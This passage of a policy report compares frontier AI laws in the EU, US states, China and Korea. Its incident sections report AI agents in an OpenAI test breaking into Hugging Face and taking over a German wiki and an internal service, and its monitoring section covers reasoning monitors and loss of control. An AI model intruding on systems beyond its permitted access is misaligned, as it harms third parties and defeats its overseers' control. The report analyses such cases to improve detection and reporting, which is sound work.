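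Accounts conflict on how the EU learned of the intrusion. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, had informed them before the news became public (The Financial Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

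The officials are better placed to know what the Commission received, but they gave no dates, and the Commission can receive a private briefing without Parliament knowing. A briefing also may not be the written report the Code calls for. The officials said the companies "will also report", which suggests more formal reports were still to come at the end of July. If so, and if the five-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI missed it. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI before 2 August, when its enforcement powers began.

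OpenAI later filed an EU incident report about a different case, in which agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

### When nobody notices

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can still allow long delays if discovery is slow. Another incident in 2026 involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June and was discovered in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

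At least a month, and perhaps three, therefore passed before any of these reporting periods could have started. The notice then came 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on the date of the discovery in August. That is longer than the EU Code's five days for a serious breach and New York's 72 hours. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if the discovery came on or after 26 August. In any case, reports under the California and EU rules would have gone to California and the EU, since neither set of rules requires a developer to notify a foreign government whose system a model has entered.

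A law could require developers to monitor well enough to find such events, and treat a long delay as evidence that the monitoring was inadequate. This would be more practical than adding a second deadline that runs from the event itself, because a developer cannot report what it does not know. The Code partly does this by requiring signatories to look for incidents. In California and New York, a large developer's duty to look for them depends on what it has promised in its framework.

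### The parts of a working process

OpenAI already had much of the technology needed for detection. It used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires these monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

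Detection also depends on outside information. Signatories to the Code must follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must tell customers and others how to report a problem. OpenAI had recently found its own agents taking over an internal service when Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent. It would have been reasonable for OpenAI to check at once whether the attacker was one of its agents, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

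Staff then triage the alert, deciding how serious it is and what to do first. On 27 June the staff on call had linked the activity to a test, and seem to have taken this as a reason to let it continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders should also record what they knew and when, because those facts may determine when a legal deadline began.

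Someone must then decide whether to report. On 5 July, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the agents' messages meant, even though another team had seen such messages in May. The company is now defining who can stop a run, approve a restart and coordinate notices to affected parties. Its published examples of these decisions do not include reporting to regulators, though it needs someone responsible for that just as much.

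Under the Code's model structure, the executives who manage risks and the response to incidents also run research or product development. They know the systems well, but a report could delay their own projects. The executive who monitors risk has no such projects and would be a better person to make the reporting decision. That person also needs a deputy, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends.

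The first report should go out before the investigation is complete. New York's form will require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The Code requires more, including the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the company's response, but it lets a company mark details as not yet known. By 25 July OpenAI could have named the victim and the models and described how it had contained them, though its full analysis took another month.

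The Code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, so the second report would have been due by 22 August. The company must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must analyze the causes and include relevant patterns such as near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents. New York allows developers to amend their reports but does not require it, so its officials may have to ask for any further information.

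Companies may hesitate to file early because they fear a report will be used against them. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts that this will always hold in practice. OpenAI has some reason for concern, since California sued it over this incident. But staying silent is also risky, especially when the victim is investigating the same attack and may publish first.

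The Code also requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years. Staff have to save evidence before repairing anything, because logs and temporary files can disappear within hours. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline.

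## Fixed pass marks in China and a conditional compute test in Korea

China has a national standard that sets a score a model must reach in a test, which none of the European or American laws does. The standard applies to public AI services regardless of how much compute was used to train their models. South Korea uses the same compute figure as the American states but adds further conditions, and in January 2026 its government believed that no model met all of them.

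### Assessment and filing in China

Seven Chinese government bodies issued interim measures in July 2023 covering generative AI services offered to the public. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most general chatbots can, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, providers do this before launch.

The measures don't specify how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, set out a method in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). That document led to a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud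 and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard and are among the companies that have to pass its test.

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as "recommended", so it is not binding on its own. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would have to persuade officials in some other way that its service was safe.

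### The tests and their pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks, and the provider writes its own questions to test for them. The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions and cover every kind of output and every language the service offers. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

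Two smaller banks test when the model refuses. One has at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and the other at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. The provider must update all three banks at least once a month.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
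|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
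| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The limit on over-refusal in the last row prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. A refusal normally contains none of the 31 risks, so such a model could get a perfect score for its answers.

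A provider apparently can't reach 90% by filtering out bad answers either, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing.

The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text of the standard. The other pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference", which may make it easier for officials to excuse a narrow miss. Under the appendix, though, if a provider misses even one of the required results for the model's output, that part of the assessment is non-compliant.

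### A model that narrowly fails

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot in China. Its reviewers check 4,000 items of training text and reject 120, so the acceptance rate is 97%, which is high enough to pass. Software checks a tenth of the data and accepts 98.5%, which also passes.

The company then tests the model. Reviewers find a listed risk in 80 of 1,000 answers, a pass rate of 92%. Software flags 95 of another 1,000, a pass rate of 90.5%. The model refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%), but it also refuses 18 of the 300 it should answer (6%). It fails because the limit for refusing questions it should answer is 15 (5%).

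The company trains the model to be less cautious and repeats the tests. The model now refuses 12 of the questions it should answer, or 4%. It also refuses fewer of the 300 questions it should refuse, but the new total of 286 is still one more than the minimum. Reviewers find 96 bad answers and the software finds 99, for pass rates of 90.4% and 90.1%. The model passes every test, although it gives more bad answers than the version that failed.

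Chance also matters when results are this close. If the company's bank has 500 questions that the model should answer and the first version refuses 30 of them, a random draw of 300 questions would include 15 or fewer of those 30 about one time in six. The standard doesn't limit how often a provider may repeat the test.

### How far the rules reach severe risks

Most of the 31 risks concern content and legality. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial wrongs or the rights of others, such as copyright, trade secrets, privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

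The list of risks doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a nerve agent could still come under terrorism, or under a general category for content that other laws prohibit. The test would show whether the model refused the question, but not whether a determined attacker could get useful help from it. The standard doesn't require testers to elicit the model's full ability. The model in the earlier example, which broke into 22 of 40 practice networks, could therefore pass every test in the table.

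The standard also has a few requirements that deal more directly with security. Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They must also monitor inputs for attacks and, if the service is used in critical infrastructure, add protections suited to the risk.

TC260 covers severe risks in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. The September 2025 version discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance and sets no pass marks, so a provider can complete the standard's tests without measuring either risk.

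Even the content rules may be hard to enforce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions in its introduction to the translated standard whether China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Korea's compute figure and the conditions attached to it

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Just one day earlier, the president had signed the decree that supplies many of its details, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems, meaning those used in sensitive fields such as healthcare and hiring.

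The safety duties apply to what the Korean government calls high-performance AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree of September 2025 also required a system to meet criteria on the state of the technology and the degree of risk, which the Minister of Science and ICT would set by notice. The final decree seems to have kept conditions beyond compute, since *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the category as tied only "in part" to training compute.

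When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the test, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). But the three models that CSIS later listed as above 10^26 operations had already been released. Either the government did not accept the outside estimates of their compute, or it thought the models failed another condition. For example, a condition about the state of the technology could have excluded GPT-4.5, which was no longer among the most capable models by January 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the government's assessment may be out of date.

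Korea's safety duties were probably not a world first, although Korean officials called them that. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied since August 2025, and California's law had been in force for three weeks.

### Duties, orders and fines

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a company that provides high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. Cooley also lists measures to protect users and a duty to report. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that if the system is also used in a high-impact field, the company must meet both sets of duties.

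The Act doesn't say which tests a developer must run. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), whose sources include Korea's Act and decree, found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction it sampled outside the EU. The Korean ministry's guidelines are more detailed and cover red-teaming, incident handling and ways to calculate compute from hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Guidelines rank lowest among the documents that implement the Act.

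The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry can impose it only on a company that ignores an order to correct a breach. The order itself could cost a developer much more, because the minister can tell it to stop the violation. For example, according to *The Law of Stop*, a company that provides high-impact AI without taking the required measures may have to withdraw the service until it has taken them.

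No such order is likely before 22 January 2027. Jie reports that the government planned a grace period of at least a year and might extend it. During that period, it would advise companies but not investigate or sanction them. The minister can issue an order only on the basis of an investigation's results, so the grace period delays orders as well as fines.

### What each design means for a developer

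A Chinese provider knows the pass marks before it starts training, so it can work out how many questions it needs, hire reviewers and run the tests as soon as it has a working model. A start-up with a small chatbot must meet the same pass marks as Alibaba, which is expensive for the start-up, but it has little doubt about what is required.

The provider can also train the model for the test. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the final assessment to use different questions. A model could learn to refuse 500 particular questions and still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. The monthly updates help a little, but officials would get a better check by testing the model on questions the provider had never seen.

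Developers in Korea can be sure that the safety duties don't apply to a model clearly below 10^26 FLOP, even if it is very capable, whereas the EU could still designate such a model. Above the threshold, they have to judge whether the model meets the other conditions. Suppose a company with over $500 million in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP that performs no better than the leading models of a year earlier. California's law covers the company, and in the EU it has to notify the Commission but can contest the presumption. In Korea, the model may fall outside the rules altogether, but the company has to reach that conclusion itself and could be wrong.

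The Korean government has set up a support desk to help companies decide whether the Act covers them. High-impact AI also has a formal confirmation procedure. The list of articles published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has no similar heading for high-performance AI, so its developers may have only the desk's advice to rely on. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* page recommends that American companies assess their compliance before launching a product in Korea.

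China's standard covers services to the public, and Korea's Act defines a developer as a company that develops AI and provides it to others. The two rules therefore probably would not have applied to the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

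## The FRONTIER Act and the choice between one federal rule and a floor

China and South Korea regulate AI through national rules. In the United States, three states have passed frontier AI laws but Congress has not, so developers must prepare for state duties that a federal law might later preempt, or override.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the leading federal proposal, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would go further than the state laws in most respects, but would stop states from adding duties in the same areas. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal law a floor.

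### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required them to hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026), but left states free to regulate how people use them. The ban on state laws and the auditing and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

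The freeze drew most of the opposition. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal researcher called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

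The sponsors then split up the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills on other subjects passed the House Science Committee in July, while the frontier safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill preempts state law in only three areas, which won over some critics. Nat Purser, in a comment published by Capitol Releases, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent.

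### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 compute threshold as the states and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers before it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
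| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; yearly registration and fee; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

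The spending test would cover some companies that are exempt from California's heavier duties. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI over three years but earned $60 million would be a large developer under the bill. Conversely, a company that earned $600 million a year but spent $300 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the bill.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after the bill became law to set minimum requirements for frameworks. California lets developers choose their own thresholds, but the Under Secretary could, for example, require numerical ones. The bill's compliance audit closely follows Illinois' version but gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents.

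The verification organisation has the broader task of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a loose standard, because an assessor who expected enormous economic benefits could accept a considerable risk. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will act on the organisation's recommendations, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill sets no penalty for a poor assessment, although the Under Secretary's rules could make corrective action compulsory.

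If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. For most other breaches the maximum is $1 million, also counted daily.

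Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require developers to report loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face intrusion is a strong example, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it by 23 July if one of the models exceeded 10^26 operations.

The bill is weaker than California's law on public statements, however. It forbids knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements only in transparency reports, while California's ban also covers a developer's other public claims about catastrophic risk. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containment after the Hugging Face incident.

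### What Section 9(b) would displace

Under Section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" requirements that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

The bill doesn't define "new." If it means duties created after the bill becomes law, the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive alongside the federal one. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, those states could no longer enforce most of their frontier laws. The second reading seems more likely, because the section bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the preemption as matching the functions the Act occupies. But developers could not be certain until a court ruled.

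On that reading, Illinois would lose its audit requirement, and both Illinois and New York would probably lose their registration schemes. The section preserves generally applicable laws, so California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set conditions on their own purchases. They could probably also keep their whistleblower rules, because those fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue over violations.

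On this reading, Section 9(b) has two gaps. First, it covers developers of any AI model, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, its developer would have no duties under the Act, and states could not require it to disclose how it managed catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Second, the section has no delayed start, but developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework, so state framework duties could end a year before the federal ones began.

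### Trahan's floor and the next Congress

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

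It can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. If a state requires a short incident report within 24 hours and the federal law requires a detailed one within 72, the state report arrives sooner but contains less information. Unless the final text lets developers choose which report to file, the safest course is to file both, so a floor would preserve some of the duplication that industry wants to end.

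H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House without Republicans, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

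Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to the same Politico report. That could lose her some of the Republican support she would need in the Senate, so a floor looks more likely to pass the House than to become law soon. Meanwhile, more states may act, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, plans to reintroduce a frontier AI bill that failed there this year.

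### What the White House documents require

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order doesn't add or remove any duties for developers, so California's law still binds them unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

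The same is true of a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law in this way.

Federal pressure can still influence state legislation. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate.

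The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, two of the subjects in the FRONTIER Act, but it is voluntary. A company that signed it and never hired an auditor would not break the law by that failure alone. But if the company falsely told the public that an auditor had checked how it manages catastrophic risk, it could violate California's ban on misleading statements.

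### The case for one rule and the case for a floor

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting differing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which it counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. It is weak evidence of the cost of three frontier laws that are largely copied from one another.

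At a debate on 1 December, the association's head, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His examples included conflicting laws on checking users' ages, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But the FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place, and the states' heaviest frontier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. His argument is stronger as a warning about the future, because other states could write frontier laws that are less compatible than the first three.

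Fiefia argued at the same debate that states can test different approaches and respond to new risks while Congress delays. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. The three-year limit was in the June draft, but the bar in H.R. 9925 is permanent, so his objection applies to it with more force. But he also thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the bill's main subject.

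Safety and consumer groups worry that a federal law would replace strong rules with weak ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

The bill as introduced would match or exceed many state requirements, so how it is carried out later is a greater concern than its text. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the rules, and a future administration could weaken them or license lenient verification organisations. Under Section 9(b), states could do little in response, whereas a floor would let them adopt stricter rules. This is the best argument for a floor, and it seems stronger than the cost argument against one, at least while so few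 states have frontier laws.

Leading developers have supported regulation, but their support doesn't settle this dispute, because a company can favor disclosure and outside audits and still want Congress to bar states from going further. Anthropic backed SB 53 while preferring a federal law, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

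### Complying while the law is unsettled

A developer can apply the strictest current state rule everywhere, keep a separate process for each state, or wait for Congress.

Waiting for Congress is the worst choice for duties already in force, because a pending bill does not excuse a company from them. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary's rules for frameworks would be due by 28 December, and existing developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. A company that had postponed all its work until Congress acted would have broken California's law for at least the first half of 2027 and missed the registration duties in New York and Illinois.

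Separate processes for each state let a company do no more than each state requires, but they create more chances for mistakes. Staff investigating an incident would have to work out whether they had 72 hours or 15 days to report it, and the company might describe the same safeguard differently in two public documents. Applying the strictest rule everywhere avoids these problems but can mean unnecessary work. If the company also puts every strict practice in its published framework, it turns voluntary precautions into enforceable promises.

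How much a company would lose if the law changed depends on what it has spent the money on.

| Spending | If Congress bars state duties | If Congress sets a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, logs, monitoring and security for model weights | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
| Frontier framework | Needs revision to meet federal minimums | Needs revision, and must still meet stricter state terms |
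| Contract for an Illinois audit | Mostly reusable for the federal compliance audit, if the contract allows | Still useful |
| State registration fees | Lost | May still be due each year |
| Legal advice on the wording of state laws | Mostly lost | Partly useful |

The most expensive technical work is therefore unlikely to be wasted. The federal bill would require much of the same evidence as the states do, and the EU requires it regardless of what Congress does. Some of the paperwork would also carry over, since the proposed federal registration form would require nearly the same details about owners and contacts as New York's.

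A sensible developer would apply the strictest rule to testing, record-keeping and incident deadlines, and handle state forms and fees separately. It can reasonably put off long commitments for duties that have not yet begun. For example, it could reserve an auditor for Illinois' 2028 requirement under a one-year contract that also covers a federal audit and lets the developer cancel if Congress removes the state duty. The developer might still owe a cancellation fee, and it would lose whatever it had paid for work specific to Illinois.

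## Meeting several laws with one set of records and tools

Evaluations, logs and compute records remain useful whatever Congress decides, so a developer has good reason to create them once and use them for every law. Although their forms, deadlines and readers differ, the EU and the three states ask for many of the same facts, such as how much compute a model's training took, how staff tested it and what the company had promised to do.

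A company that keeps its facts in one place is also less likely to tell two authorities different things. Officials may well compare what they receive. The New York State Legislature's text lets the state's AI office share incident reports and summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, and Illinois can share incident reports with the federal government.

### The parts of the system

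A compute ledger is a running record of the operations used to develop each model. Each job has a row listing the model, dates, purpose, number of operations and counting method. Staff enter planned jobs as well as finished ones, so the company can forecast each model's total. The forecast determines when the EU's two-week notification period begins and shows, before training starts, whether the state laws will apply.

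A company needs more than one compute total per model because the laws count compute differently. The EU includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the state laws don't mention. Suppose a model takes 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train and another 10^25 to generate its private synthetic training data. The EU total is 1.05 × 10^26, but under state law the company could argue for 9.5 × 10^25, just below the state threshold. If staff record the purpose of the compute in every row, they can calculate both figures, and can recalculate if a regulator rejects the company's reading.

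Staff should also set a warning level below each threshold. If they use the EU's 30% margin of error for both thresholds, the levels are 7.7 × 10^24 for the EU and 7.7 × 10^25 for the states. The ledger should record the previous year's revenue, including affiliates' revenue, because the heavier state duties depend on it.

An evaluation register does the same job for tests. These two entries use the 40 practice networks from the earlier example:

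| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release candidate, hash 3f9a | Same candidate without refusal training, hash b27c |
| Settings | One attempt per network, no tools | Ten attempts per network, command line |
| Elicitation | One plain instruction | Instructions improved over two weeks |
| Threshold, fixed beforehand | 20 networks | 20 networks |
| Score | 4 | 22 |
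| Refusals | 9, scored as failures | None |
| Faults | None found | Two networks crashed; staff reran them |
| Reviewer | Engineer from another team | Same engineer |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. An auditor can use it to check which version staff tested. If staff find a mistake, they should add a corrected entry and leave the old one in place, so that nobody can quietly remove a bad result. The register supplies the results for the EU Model Report and the states' transparency reports. It can also help a company show that a public statement was reasonable at the time.

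The frontier framework needs version control, which records who changed a text, when and why. All three states require a large developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Staff can divide the framework into numbered promises and link each one to a responsible person and to the evidence that the company kept it. An auditor could then start from the version in force on the day of a release and follow the links.

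METR's example framework, which aims to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53, includes a key showing which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A company can use the key to find what it has to rewrite when one law changes. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either set of rules, and does not believe that the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels.

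Release gates are points where work stops until someone has checked the records and approved the next step. Several come long before release. The EU Code calls for quick tests during training, and METR's draft calls for further tests after each later phase of training and before the model receives new tools or new teams gain access to it. A gate before extensive internal use also helps developers comply with the state laws, since a framework must cover that decision. If a manager overrides a gate, the system should record the manager's name and reasons.

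The last part is an archive of unredacted documents. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires companies to keep the information they redact for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule, but other retention periods are longer. If a company releases a model in July 2027 and withdraws it in July 2035, it must keep the EU documentation until 2037 and its unredacted Illinois audit reports until 2040. So each document in the archive needs a deletion date that staff can recalculate when a model goes out of use.

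### One company with two models

Suppose a company and its affiliates had combined revenue of $600 million in 2026. The company plans to train model A with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and model B with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and has never trained a model above either threshold. It has signed the EU Code, has engineers in California, New York and Illinois working on both models, and will offer both in the EU and across the United States.

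The company approves its plans on 11 January 2027, starts training both models on 1 March and releases them on 1 July. Under the laws as they stand in January 2027, its main dates would be as follows.

| Date | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | EU notification period begins | Same |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the European Commission | Same |
| 22 February | Last day to approve the framework for the EU | Same |
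| 1 March, training starts | Framework due at the AI Office | Same, and publish a framework for California and New York; have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois |
| March to June | Quick tests at the points the company has chosen | Same |
| 30 April | No state duty | First summary of risks from internal use |
| 1 July, release | Complete the EU risk assessment and give the AI Office a Model Report | Same, and publish a transparency report for the three states |
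| 30 July and 30 October | No state duty | Further summaries of risks from internal use |
| 1 January 2028 | Update the Model Report if A is still among the company's most capable models | Update the Model Report; Illinois' framework and audit duties begin |

From 1 March, the state rules on incidents, whistleblowers and misleading statements also apply to the company because of B. New York's Act does not give the company extra time to publish a framework after training starts, and California's does not appear to either.

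Model A triggers none of these state duties, even though Model B makes the company a large frontier developer. The frameworks and transparency reports only have to cover models above 10^26 operations. If Model A were involved in a serious incident, the company would have to report it to the AI Office, while the Illinois General Assembly's text only encourages the company to report incidents involving smaller models.

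The registration date depends on where the company works, because the duty to register begins when it starts work on a frontier model in the state. If all its engineers and computers were in Texas, the company could argue that it need not register until it released B. It still could not avoid the laws altogether. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that they reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

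Lawyers have disagreed about when transparency reporting starts in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, gave the date as 1 January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, which fits the text of the Act better. The company must publish a report on B for California and New York in July 2027 anyway, so following the earlier date in Illinois adds little work.

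The order of release can reduce the work further. If the company completed B's assessment and Model Report first, it might be able to treat A as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code and so not need external evaluators for A.

### The same company with $400 million in revenue

If the company's 2026 revenue had been $400 million, the EU columns of its plan would be the same, because the EU threshold has no revenue test. The company would still notify the Commission, evaluate both models and send two Model Reports.

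In the three states, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. For B, it would no longer have to:

- publish and follow a framework
- summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report
- send summaries of risks from internal use
- register in New York and Illinois and pay their fees
- hire an Illinois auditor
- run an anonymous internal channel for employees.

It would still have the duties that apply to every frontier developer, including a short transparency report on B and incident reports. But the states' civil penalties apply only to large developers, so it could break the reporting rule without facing a penalty under any of the three Acts.

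The company saves mostly on publication, filing and outside review. It still needs the ledger, the tests and a framework for the EU. The relief could also be short-lived. If the company's revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would need a public framework on 1 January 2028, and the Illinois audit duty would apply 90 days later.

### What the laws can share

| Record | Use in the EU | Use in the states | Main difference |
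|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ledger | Notification to the Commission | Working out whether the law applies | The totals may differ |
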